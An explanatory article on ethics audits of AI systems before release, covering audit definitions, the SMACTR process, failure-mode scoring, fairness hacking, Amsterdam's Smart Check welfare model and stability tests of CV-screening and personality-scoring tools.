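# Ethics audits of AI systems before release: checking stability and fairness

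## What an ethics audit of an AI product is

An ethics audit is a structured check of an AI system against stated ethical, legal or technical criteria, ending in recorded findings. Employers, banks, hospitals and prisons use AI systems to sort job applicants, approve loans, pick out patients for extra care and estimate who will reoffend. The people affected rarely see how these systems work and usually cannot opt out. Two organisations are responsible for a system: the developer, which builds it, and the deployer, which uses it on people. A bank that writes its own credit model is both. An audit before release assigns someone to look for problems while the developer can still repair or drop the system, and before the deployer has turned anyone down. Most of the work is checking whether the system gives consistent results and whether it treats groups of people fairly.

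### The parts of an audit

The usual definition of an audit comes from accountants and engineers, who were auditing long before anyone audited software that learns from data. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) uses the definition in a standard from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which describes an audit as an "independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to existing rules. These rules may be anything from a law to the project's own plan. The standard (IEEE, 2008) doesn't cover how to decide that an audit is necessary or what anyone should do with the results. IEEE made it inactive in 2019, but the definition still works. In practice, an audit has five parts: an object, criteria, evidence, findings and a report.

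Suppose a developer sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each from 0 to 100, and passes everyone with 70 or more to a recruiter.

The object is whatever the auditor examines, and choosing it is harder than it sounds. Galdon Clavell (2023), in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the European Data Protection Board, separates the model (the trained algorithm) from the system (the whole technology around it) and the process (everything that happens to a case, including how people use the decision). In the CV tool, the model produces the score. The system includes the software that turns a PDF into text, and the process includes a recruiter who may never look at the rejected CVs. If the PDF software garbles CVs with two columns, an auditor who tests only the model will miss the problem. Most available measures have the same limitation. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as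 Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count of measures for responsible AI in which more than 57% targeted the model and only 3% the full system.

An audit criterion is a requirement against which the auditor compares the evidence. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) let auditors draw criteria from statutes, an organisation's own policies or the requirements of other interested parties. For the CV tool, one criterion might be that the shortlisting decision differs between the PDF and plain-text versions of the same CV in at most 1% of cases.

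ISO defines audit evidence as information that is relevant to the audit criteria and that others can verify. The EU's railway agency, ERA, reprints this definition in its glossary entry *Audit evidence*. A log of 1,000 CVs, each submitted in both file formats, meets the definition, but a salesman's assurance that the format makes no difference does not. If the decision changes for 34 of the CVs, the auditor compares this 3.4% with the permitted 1% and records a nonconformity, which is one kind of finding. Findings can also identify a risk or record good practice, according to ERA's *Audit findings*.

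The auditor then writes a report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say every report should state the audit's scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. It should also state a level of assurance, which reflects how much the auditor had to take on the company's word. They would give the company's board the full report and the public a shortened one.

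People disagree about the word "independent" in the IEEE definition. According to Davis and colleagues, aircraft certifiers require outside auditors, a traceable procedure that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole system needs a test of the whole system. Much of what is called AI auditing lacks that outside oversight. ISO is more permissive and counts an organisation's check on itself as a first-party audit. Ethics audits before release can be internal or external, and a reader should find out early whether the auditor was an employee, a hired outsider or someone with no commercial tie.

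### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

People use "audit" loosely for several related activities. The CV tool could go through all of them, and its owner would learn something different from each.

A benchmark evaluation runs the model on a fixed set of test cases and produces a score. For example, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave language models pairs of CVs in which one candidate was clearly better qualified, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose that candidate in 96% of the pairs. Such a figure would be useful evidence about the CV tool, but someone would still have to decide what figure is good enough, check that the pairs resemble the employer's real applicants, and record a verdict. *Audit Cards* (2025) likewise treats the evaluation as a test run within the audit. Brundage and colleagues add a further term, verification, for confirming one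 specific claim, such as a developer's statement that its tool deletes names before scoring.

An impact assessment anticipates a system's effects on equality, human rights, data protection and similar matters, according to the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry. The CV tool's developer could carry one out with only a sketch of the product, asking what will happen to applicants with career breaks and whether a rejected person can appeal. This is also the natural time to ask whether anyone should build the tool. Galdon Clavell concedes that an audit is a poor prompt for that question because it starts from a system that already exists. Raji and colleagues address this problem by including a social impact assessment near the beginning of the audit and treating abandonment of the product as a possible outcome.

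A certificate is an independent body's written assurance that a product meets specific requirements, as ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains. ISO itself writes standards and leaves certification to others. An employer shopping for the CV tool would see the certificate and perhaps the name of a standard, but not necessarily the 34 CVs whose outcome depended on the file format, or whether anyone had looked for them. A good audit can find that a product fails, but a product gets a certificate only if it passes. Conformity assessment is the broader term for demonstrating that a product meets requirements, by testing, inspection or certification. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) places it before the product reaches the market.

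### From outside audits to audits before release

The audits that made the subject well known were done by outsiders on systems already in use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a study of COMPAS, a score used in US courts to estimate who will reoffend, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) still uses it as its example of an AI audit. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested facial analysis systems that companies had been selling for some time. The systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

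Gebru also co-wrote a 2020 paper with Raji and other colleagues that proposed a five-stage audit, carried out by a company's own employees before launch. They described the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". They argued against relying on outside auditors for two reasons. Outside audits tend to come after a system has already hurt people, and by then its problems can be hard to trace to a source. Outsiders also see only the system's outputs, because companies guard training data and intermediate models as trade secrets.

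Auditing before release is only partly established in practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) still described audits as usually happening once a system is in use. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues agree in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), and prefer the word "assurance" for work that continues throughout a system's life and examines both how people built it and what it produces. However, the IEEE definition doesn't specify when an audit should happen, and DSIT lists bias audits as suitable during development, at deployment and in live operation. Of the 58 publications on auditing whole AI systems that Davis and colleagues reviewed, about two-thirds proposed or theorised an approach instead of applying an existing one.

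During development, an auditor of the CV tool can read the training data and ask whether the tool should imitate ten years of one firm's hiring decisions. Just before release, the auditor can test the exact version, settings and cut-off that the employer will use. After release, the auditor can study results for real applicants and, eventually, some evidence of who did the job well.

The audit before release is the last check before the tool affects people, but it cannot be the last one ever. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can be accurate when the auditor writes it and misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions fail, with fresh reviews after a new release or a serious incident. They have the largest AI companies in mind, but a small CV tool that runs on one of those companies' models has the same problem.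 *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a test of language models as CV screeners, compared each model's 0–100 ratings with its own yes-or-no shortlisting decisions. The cut-off score that best matched the two ranged from 53 to 73 across models. A developer who swaps one model for another and leaves the cut-off at 70 may therefore change the hiring rule unintentionally.

### Why ordinary quality assurance is not enough

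Software companies already test their products before release, checking that the program does not crash, answers in time and reaches its target accuracy. Raji and colleagues explain what these tests miss with a comparison from environmental studies, in which a power plant can produce electricity without interruption while polluting the river. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports that the journalist Hilke Schellmann tested automated phone-interview software and received "English competency" scores for a candidate who spoke only German or Chinese. A test for crashes would not have caught this, because the software ran and returned a score.

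An ethics audit therefore looks for properties that a working product can lack. Output stability means that the same case gets nearly the same output when only irrelevant things change. The order in which a recruiter uploads two CVs should not matter, but all four language models in *Can AI Judge You?* picked the stronger CV significantly more often when it came second. Performance stability means that error rates stay within stated limits over time and when the system moves from test data to real use. A CV tool tested on software engineers may do much worse on nurses. In most audits, fairness concerns how the system treats groups of people, especially protected groups, whose members share a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which the law forbids discrimination. Fairness has several competing measures.

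A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a tool that rejects every applicant is perfectly stable, and so is one that takes ten points off every applicant over fifty.

Rhea and colleagues found that some audit papers call consistency "stability", while others call it "reliability" or "robustness", and several influential lines of work leave it out altogether. They use "stability" to mean that small changes in the input lead to small changes in the output, and they note that "robustness" tends to suggest resistance to deliberate attack. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency and robustness as separate parts of reliability. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) collects several definitions of robustness and finds that stable performance is central to all of them. When a vendor calls a product robust, it makes sense to ask what the vendor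 changed and what stayed the same.

There is a further problem, which averages hide. A system can look fair across groups and still be close to arbitrary for particular people. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, showed this with public data on COMPAS cases. They did not test COMPAS itself. They drew 101 slightly different training sets from the same records, trained a model on each, and asked all 101 models about the same people. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the models agree about a person. If *B*₀ models predict that someone will not reoffend and *B*₁ predict that he will, out of *B* in total, then

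self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

The score is 1 when all 101 models agree and just under 0.5, no better than a coin toss, when they split 50 to 51. About half of the people in the test data scored below 0.7, which means at least 19 models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter scored effectively 0.5. The average gaps in error rates between racial groups were fairly small, so an auditor who compared only those gaps would have seen little to worry about. But a court would use one model, and for nearly a quarter of these people, its prediction would depend on which records happened to be in its training set.

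Researchers don't yet know how common this is. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied the risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, with records of about 17,500 releases. They found that similarly accurate models can agree about individuals far more than the theoretical worst case suggests. The two results are compatible because Singh and Castillo compared simple point-scoring models with similar accuracy, while Cooper and colleagues used a more flexible kind of model and varied the training data. The amount of arbitrariness seems to depend on the task and the type of model, so an auditor has to measure it each time.

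A trained model can make different decisions when only the precision of its arithmetic changes. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested this by keeping the model, the records and the cut-offs fixed. With a small language model and 204,204 decisions, a coarser number format flipped 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. Only about 38% of the records that flipped on either processor flipped on both. No fairness verdict changed under the study's main tests, but group statistics could not have revealed the flips. To find them, an auditor has to compare the decisions case by case.

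## The steps of an audit before release

Before comparing a system's decisions case by case, auditors have to find out what the system is for and what could go wrong with it. Afterwards, someone has to decide whether to release it. Raji and colleagues proposed an audit in 2020 that covers this whole sequence in five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They call it SMACTR, after the stages, and demonstrate it on an invented consultancy, Company X, which has committed to transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy.

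Company X has two clients. One runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse, like the ones some child-welfare agencies already use.

### Scoping and mapping

Scoping starts with two documents from the product team, one describing what the product should do and the other stating the principles it must follow. The auditors hardly work with the system itself at this stage. They look at similar products, from their own company or elsewhere, to find where harm might arise. They then write an ethical review, which covers who the product is likely to affect and how, and a social impact assessment, in which they list the possible harms and assess how severe each would be in the setting where people will use the product. Raji and colleagues also want an ethics board to examine the project, with independent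 experts and members of marginalised groups taking part, because developers can't always see their own assumptions.

The worst foreseeable result of the photo booth is a customer who feels annoyed or left out, while the worst for the child-abuse tool is a dead child or a family broken up for no reason.

During mapping, the auditors record who worked on what, read the files on earlier versions, and interview engineers and managers. They produce a stakeholder map, a diagram of the development process, an overview of the system's components and a record of the interviews. The interviews can reveal harmful choices that may have seemed sensible to the people who made them and may not show up in any metric. For example, an engineer on the child-abuse tool might have adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms and thought of this as a technical decision. It is a moral decision, because the change spares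 innocent families an investigation and keeps the caseload manageable but causes the tool to miss more children in danger.

The smile detector also no longer looks harmless at this stage. Some autistic people show pleasure differently, and people in some cultures don't smile for formal photographs, so the camera may never take their picture.

### Scoring what could go wrong

During mapping, the auditors begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which they later use to decide what to test first. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces the method to a 1949 US military procedure and credits Ford with bringing it to the car industry in the 1970s.

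Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out the steps. A team lists everything the system has to do and the ways each function could fail. For each failure, it scores the severity of the effect from 1 to 10. It then looks for the cause and scores how likely the failure is to occur, and looks for the controls that might catch the failure and scores the chance of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a number for ranking the failures:

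risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale as running from least to most likely to be detected. The multiplication only makes sense the other way round, with 10 for a failure that nobody would catch, and engineers normally score it that way. Suppose a team scored three failures of the child-abuse tool as follows:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
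|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a family that poses no danger | 8 | 5 | 5 | 200 |
| Sends a report to the wrong district, causing a short delay | 3 | 9 | 6 | 162 |
| Rates a child in danger as low-risk | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The misdirected report ranks slightly above the child in danger because it happens so often. A team that strictly followed the ranking would fix the misdirected reports before the failure that could kill someone.

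Raji and colleagues use a simpler chart that leaves out detection, and they rate each risk high, mid or low by its likelihood and severity. They put failures that are both likely and dangerous at the top but don't give a rule for the rest, so an auditor can decide beforehand to rate any possible death high. Auditors judge severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews, but they need test results to judge likelihood, so they can't finish the chart until the testing stage.

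FMEA works upwards from single parts, and the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* warns that it can't detect complex failures of a whole system. Suppose the child-abuse tool gives a score, the caseworker trusts it too much, the agency keeps records only of the families it investigates, and the developer trains the next version on those records. Each part has worked as designed, but the tool may keep missing the same children. Rismani and colleagues describe a method that suits this problem better, called system theoretic process analysis. The team draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, then asks what would happen if an instruction were missing, wrong or late. The 30 industry practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed saw value in both methods, although they had just had only a five-minute introduction to each.

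### Fixing the criteria before the tests

In the artifact collection stage, the auditors go through a checklist of documents that the project should already have produced, including the model cards and datasheets that describe a model and its training data. If something is missing, they can write it themselves or make the product team write it. The documents on the smile detector show two problems. About 78% of the faces in its training data, a public collection of celebrity photographs, belong to people aged 45 or under. People could also misuse the detector by taking a smile as proof that a person is happy.

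This is the last good time to decide what the tests will measure. For the CV tool, the auditor needs the exact version of everything that affects the score, including the software that reads PDFs.

The auditor also needs a written statement of the intended use. Raji and colleagues borrow this idea from medical devices, and point out that the same algorithm carries very different risks when it identifies cats and when it identifies tumours. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission says that its teams also consider "unsupported uses", which are foreseeable uses that nobody designed or evaluated the system for. For the CV tool, one such use would be choosing which existing staff to make redundant.

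The affected population must match the applicants the employer gets. The cut-off must also be the one the employer uses, because men and women may pass at similar rates at 60 and at different rates at 70. Finally, the auditor needs pass marks for the tool. For example, its rejection rates for well-qualified men and women might have to differ by at most three percentage points, measured on at least 2,000 well-qualified applicants of each sex. All of this should go into a dated document before anyone sees a result.

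The date matters because an auditor who picks the measures afterwards can choose to report only the favourable ones. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. They simulated 100 people, gave each of them 1,000 random yes-or-no characteristics, and imagined an algorithm that was right 75% of the time for everyone, so there was no bias to find. But when they divided the people by each characteristic, some groups did noticeably worse by chance and others showed no difference. An auditor could therefore have picked results that made the algorithm look either biased or fair.

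Choosing among fairness measures can hide bias just as well. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on a US survey of medical care to predict how much care people would use, then compared racial groups on 12 fairness measures. Four indicated bias against white people and eight against black people. In another simulation, they made the algorithm's accuracy differ by 0.7 between two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, and three of the 12 measures still showed no significant bias.

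The usual statistical correction for checking many characteristics can also help someone hide a problem. An auditor who checks many characteristics should demand stronger evidence for each, and the simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of checks. In the medical data, one measure showed a gap of 12.1 percentage points between racial groups, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 23.8, so the gap was barely statistically significant. After a correction for all 134 characteristics in the data, the range stretched from 33.4 points in the same direction to 9.3 in the other, and the gap was no longer significant. This correction is right for someone who really searched all 134 characteristics for gaps, but a developer who only wants to hide the racial gap could get the same result by adding 133 irrelevant characteristics.

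Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the groups and measures in advance, justifying the choice, and labelling any later findings as exploratory. In the longer run, they want researchers to register their plans before collecting data, as some scientists already do. They are less sure about publishing every measure because the results may contradict each other, though doing so can expose hidden moral assumptions. These steps help little if the developer has already run the tests privately and proposes only the measures it knows it will pass. Someone else should choose the measures, or at least ask what the developer has already tried.

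### Testing the two products

The auditors now go through the risks listed in the FMEA. Much of the testing Raji and colleagues describe is adversarial, meaning that the auditor makes up inputs likely to cause a failure. For the smile detector, these are pictures designed to make it misclassify. For the child-abuse tool, the auditors invent family profiles and vary details that correlate with ethnicity or poverty, to see whether the score changes when it shouldn't.

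The detector works worse for some groups that were rare in its training data, which puts the fairness principle at risk. Both products also threaten privacy, because one handles faces and the other handles children's records. The auditors file the test results, complete the risk chart and update the FMEA.

Raji and colleagues propose using these tests to estimate the likelihood of failure, but inputs designed to cause a failure can only show that it is possible, not how often ordinary customers will run into it. If 30 out of 100 trick photographs fool the smile detector, the failure rate in a shopping centre could be 1% or 20%. The auditors also need a representative sample to estimate that rate.

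### Checks that are not statistical

A tool that passes all these tests may still be one that nobody should use. *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a collection of checklists written from a data protection perspective, includes 86 question cards from the PLOT4ai project. The first card's question is whether the task is completely clear, and the card recommends discussing other ways to solve the problem. Sometimes a simple data analysis is enough, without AI. Another card covers systems that might wrongly attribute actions to a person or group, and recommends that developers consider dropping the system if they can't reduce the risks.

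The answer to whether a system's purpose is legitimate depends partly on who gives it. Amsterdam spent several years on Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. It wrote in March 2022 that using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council got the city to drop some variables, including age, but this didn't address its objection to the project as a whole.

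The remaining checks concern what happens to a person after the decision. The PLOT4ai cards call for clear information about the algorithm's logic. They also call for an accessible way for people to contest a decision and get compensation, including people whose data the system was never meant to collect. Staff need specific training in overseeing the algorithm, and this training has to prevent automation bias, the habit of going along with whatever the machine recommends.

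An auditor can test these arrangements directly. For the CV tool, the auditor can read the rejection letter to see whether it mentions the tool, then file an appeal and see who replies. If that person can't see the original CV or change the outcome, there is no real appeal. The auditor can also count how often recruiters overrule the tool's score. If they never do, they are probably not reviewing it.

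### The verdict

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the test results with the principles from the scoping stage and plan with the engineers how to fix what they can. They collect the documents in an algorithmic design history file. Raji and colleagues took this idea from medicine, where device makers must keep evidence of how they designed, checked and changed a product. The file should let a later reader reconstruct the important decisions, and the auditors summarize it in a report. Management then decides whether to release the system, advised by auditors who work for the same company and share its interests.

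Management can make one of four decisions. If the product has met every criterion, management can release it as it is. Otherwise, it can release the product with conditions, delay it until the team has fixed something and the auditors have tested it again, or cancel it.

Company X can go ahead with the smile detector once it has made some changes. It might retrain the detector on more varied faces and treat a smile as a pose that people like in photographs, with no claim about their feelings. The automatic trigger would be off by default, and customers would have to read how the booth stores their picture before turning it on. The child-abuse tool may be delayed or cancelled, because the company would have to look further into whether such a tool is ethical at all and whether its team can make the necessary repairs.

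When a system works less well for one group than for another, the engineers will want to know how close to parity is close enough. Raji and colleagues don't propose a number, but they think ethics could develop standards like those in safety engineering, where engineers usually define the maximum risk they will tolerate.

Statistical significance can't set the limit. With enough data, even a trivial gap is significant, and Meding and Hagendorff give the example of two groups of adults whose average heights differ by a millimetre. An auditor with too little data may be unable to give a verdict. For example, the medical model's gap is somewhere between 0.3 and 23.8 points, so if the limit were five points, the model could pass or fail badly.

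The answer also has to depend on what the error does to people. A three-point gap in missed smiles is a nuisance, but the same gap in false accusations of child abuse would mean 300 extra families wrongly accused for every 10,000 innocent families in the worse-treated group. Auditors can also compare the system with whatever it would replace, as Amsterdam did by measuring the bias of its own caseworkers. This is useful, but it sets a low bar if the existing process is unfair.

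### How organisations run these reviews

Interviews by Rismani and colleagues in the summer of 2022 show how companies can struggle to put an ethics framework into practice. Participants from four of the six companies said they had formal ethics reviews, but some reviews were optional, and reviewers sometimes lacked the power to act on their findings. Companies rewarded product teams for launches, and an ethics analyst said it was hard to get these teams to fix problems "because they just want to launch the product". A programme manager described teams asking "What's fair enough?" and worrying about being liable for a wrong answer.

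Reviews have since become routine at some large companies. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Employees answer a few factual questions, and an automatic system sends them the requirements that match the level of risk. More than 450 cases went through a separate review for "sensitive uses", meaning those that could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. According to Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a specially assigned employee gathers the facts of each such case, looks for guidance from similar ones and takes the harder cases to a working group.

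These figures count reviews, not the products that reviewers stopped. Microsoft claims to have declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Without Microsoft's files, an outsider can't tell whether these were finished products or ideas that nobody had spent much on.

The US government has published more about individual systems. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, White House budget director Vought (2025) ordered federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI and to stop using any system whose risks they could not properly reduce. According to the National Law Review, the safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to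 comply.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the stage before deployment, and kept 90 in operation. It is unclear whether bad reviews led to the four withdrawals. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Both changes may have been justified, since the Energy Department's two were general office assistants. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

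Smart Check is a clearer case of a review that ended in cancellation, though only after a live trial. Amsterdam had defined fairness as spreading the burden of wrongful investigations equally across groups. The first model failed to meet this standard in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and it also wrongly flagged men more often. The team reweighted the past cases in the training data, after which Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The city then, in effect, released the model with conditions. It explained in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms that an employee would check the flagged applications and that the city would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

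In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and a human also reviewed each one. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. Journalists later analysed the data and found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had not checked for this. An audit that tests only a fixed list of groups can miss such biases unless it also includes exploratory analysis.

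The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, cancelled the project. By the city's estimate, it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The work went back to the caseworkers. According to the city's tests, they were also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

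## Testing whether the same case gets the same answer

An auditor can test output stability without knowing the right answers, whereas Amsterdam's team had to know which applications deserved a closer look before it could count wrongful flags. The auditor submits a case, changes a detail that shouldn't affect the result, submits it again and compares the two outputs. If a CV scores 74 as a PDF and 61 as a Word file, at least one of the scores is wrong.

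### An audit of two personality tests

Rhea and colleagues tested Humantic AI and Crystal in this way. The vendors claimed that both products could work out a job applicant's personality from a CV or a social media profile. The tests ran from November 2020 to September 2021, so the results are dated, but the method is still a good model. It also needs no help from the vendor, since the auditors bought ordinary subscriptions for about $3,000.

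Both tools scored applicants on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, the four traits of a commercial personality scheme called DiSC. Humantic AI gave each trait a score from 0 to 10 and added the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists have studied far more. Crystal divided 100 points among the four DiSC traits. Employers could rank applicants by how closely they matched an ideal employee. DiSC's website advises against using DiSC to screen applicants, but Rhea and colleagues did not pursue that objection and tested the assumptions built into the two products.

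They followed eight steps:

1. Describe how people use the system, what goes in and what comes out.
2. Identify what the vendor assumes about stability. Humantic AI let employers rank one person's CV against another's LinkedIn profile, which makes sense only if the source doesn't matter.
3. List the things that shouldn't affect the score. Psychologists call these facets.
4. Collect data from people like those the system will score.
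5. Make pairs of inputs that differ in one facet and, as far as possible, nothing else.
6. Choose the measures of stability and the pass marks.
7. Run both versions through the system.
8. Calculate how much the scores changed.

The participants were 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 89 supplied a CV, 92 a LinkedIn address and 32 a Twitter name. The auditors varied the CV's file format, whether it contained a link to the student's LinkedIn profile, the source scored (CV, LinkedIn or Twitter) and the time of scoring.

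Humantic AI often gave a CV exactly the same scores as the LinkedIn profile it linked to. To find out why, the auditors submitted fake CVs that were blank except for an email address the tool had previously processed alongside a LinkedIn link. The tool returned the personality scores from the LinkedIn profile, because it had stored the connection between the two. CVs could also affect profiles. Submitting a CV containing words like "sneaky" changed the score of the linked profile. Because one test could contaminate the next, the auditors had to strip names, email addresses and links from the CVs before they could trust any comparison.

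### Three measures of change

The first measure, Spearman's rank correlation, shows whether candidates keep their order. If no two candidates tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of people and *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Rhea and colleagues took their pass marks from a psychometrics textbook, which calls 0.90 the "bare minimum" for tests used to make decisions about individuals and 0.95 the desirable standard. Even 0.90 leaves room for serious changes. If the top two of five candidates swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is exactly 0.90. The tool passes, and someone else gets the job.

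Ranks can't reveal a general shift. If the PDF format adds ten points to every score, the order stays the same and the correlation is 1, but an applicant who sends a Word file may miss the cut-off. The second measure, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, tests for such shifts. It takes the change in each person's score, ranks the changes by size, and compares the sum of the ranks for rises with the sum for falls. This gives a p-value, the probability of an imbalance at least this large if there were no real shift.

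Rhea and colleagues corrected the results for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction lowered the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.0025 for the 20 tests of Crystal and to about 0.0005 for the 99 tests of Humantic AI. They also used the milder Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/99, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Both corrections favour the vendor, because they make a shift harder to detect and a tool passes when the auditor finds none.

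The third measure, L1 distance, adds up the changes in a person's scores, ignoring their direction. If Crystal moves 30 points from one trait to another, the distance is 60 out of a possible 200, or 0.30. Rhea and colleagues set no pass mark for this measure.

A tool can pass on one measure and fail on another. When the auditors compared PDF and plain-text CVs, Crystal failed on rank order, but its scores showed no general shift because the rises and falls cancelled out. Two people's steadiness scores jumped from around 30 to around 60 when they used a PDF, and two others' fell by about half. This failure could keep someone from getting a job. Humantic AI passed on rank order when it scored the same CVs 31 days apart, with every rank correlation above 0.96. Its median score for openness fell from 6.15 to 6.13, which is too small a change to matter but counted as a significant shift under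 the milder correction.

### What the two tools did

Crystal's correlations between file formats ranged from 0.82 for dominance to 0.92 for steadiness, and two of its four traits fell below the bare minimum. Humantic AI's correlations were at least 0.98 for every trait. Crystal's result is somewhat uncertain because the auditors scored the PDFs months before the plain-text versions. They ruled out a change in the software because Crystal gave identical scores to the same text a month apart. But they ran that test in April 2021, so it doesn't rule out an update between January and March.

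Adding a LinkedIn link to a CV greatly changed Humantic AI's personality scores. Correlations between scores with and without the link ranged from 0.08 for extraversion to 0.69 for conscientiousness in the DiSC scheme. The study at one point describes these runs as four months apart, but its run dates are about two weeks apart. More importantly, the tool was probably scoring the LinkedIn profile instead of the CV. That would explain the instability but not excuse it, since an applicant would still get different personality scores for adding a link.

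The cleanest comparison for Crystal is between CVs and LinkedIn profiles, because it scored both on the same day. The correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. The study reports no general shift in Crystal's scores, but its own figures show one for influence in this comparison, with a p-value of 0.0012, below the threshold of 0.0025. For the 27 students whose CVs didn't mention LinkedIn, Humantic AI's correlations between the two sources ranged from −0.31 to 0.30, which is close to no relation.

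Both tools also scored the students' LinkedIn profiles differently seven to ten months later. This is weaker evidence against the tools because the students could have edited their profiles in the meantime.

The sample was small and narrow, and the auditors had to leave out the 11 Twitter accounts for which Humantic AI produced no scores. They didn't know how employers used the scores, so they couldn't say how many people would have lost an interview. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate, but the auditors declined. They had no reason to think the company changed its product in response, but they couldn't rule it out.

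### Why a consistent score can still be wrong

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. A valid test has to be reliable. In classical test theory, a score is the person's true score plus an error, and a test's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If a personality test has a reliability of 0.25, its scores can't correlate with job performance at more than 0.5, even if personality completely determines performance.

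But a reliable test may not be valid. Humantic AI gave 21 Twitter accounts identical scores seven to nine months apart, but a system that stored its first answer would do the same. When Rhea and colleagues compared Twitter scores with CV scores for 20 people, the correlations ranged from −0.52 to 0.23. The scores from at least one of the two sources were therefore a poor description of these people, even if they were consistent over time.

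Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured both properties on the same candidates. They invented 102 applicants for 17 occupations and wrote each CV in five ways: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the kind of garbling that file conversion causes. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. Each language model scored every remaining version separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs.

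The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs with a known winner. But a change in presentation altered 30% of its pairwise results, and between 29% and 46% across the six models. These changes included ties that became narrow leads, as well as reversals. The models were small and freely available, so newer commercial ones may do better. An auditor who tested only stability would have preferred a simple keyword search, for which only 4% of results changed, even though it picked the stronger candidate just 49% of the time.

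To test validity, an auditor needs cases with a known answer. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* creates them by taking a CV that meets a job's requirements and removing some required qualifications or adding some preferred ones. Stability tests check only whether a tool ignores irrelevant changes, but a valid tool must also respond to relevant ones like these.

### When retraining changes the verdict

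Cooper and colleagues found that many people's predictions in the COMPAS data depended on which records happened to be in the training set. Resubmitting CVs can't reveal this kind of arbitrariness. Crystal gave the same text the same scores every time, but nobody outside the company could tell what scores a retrained version would have given.

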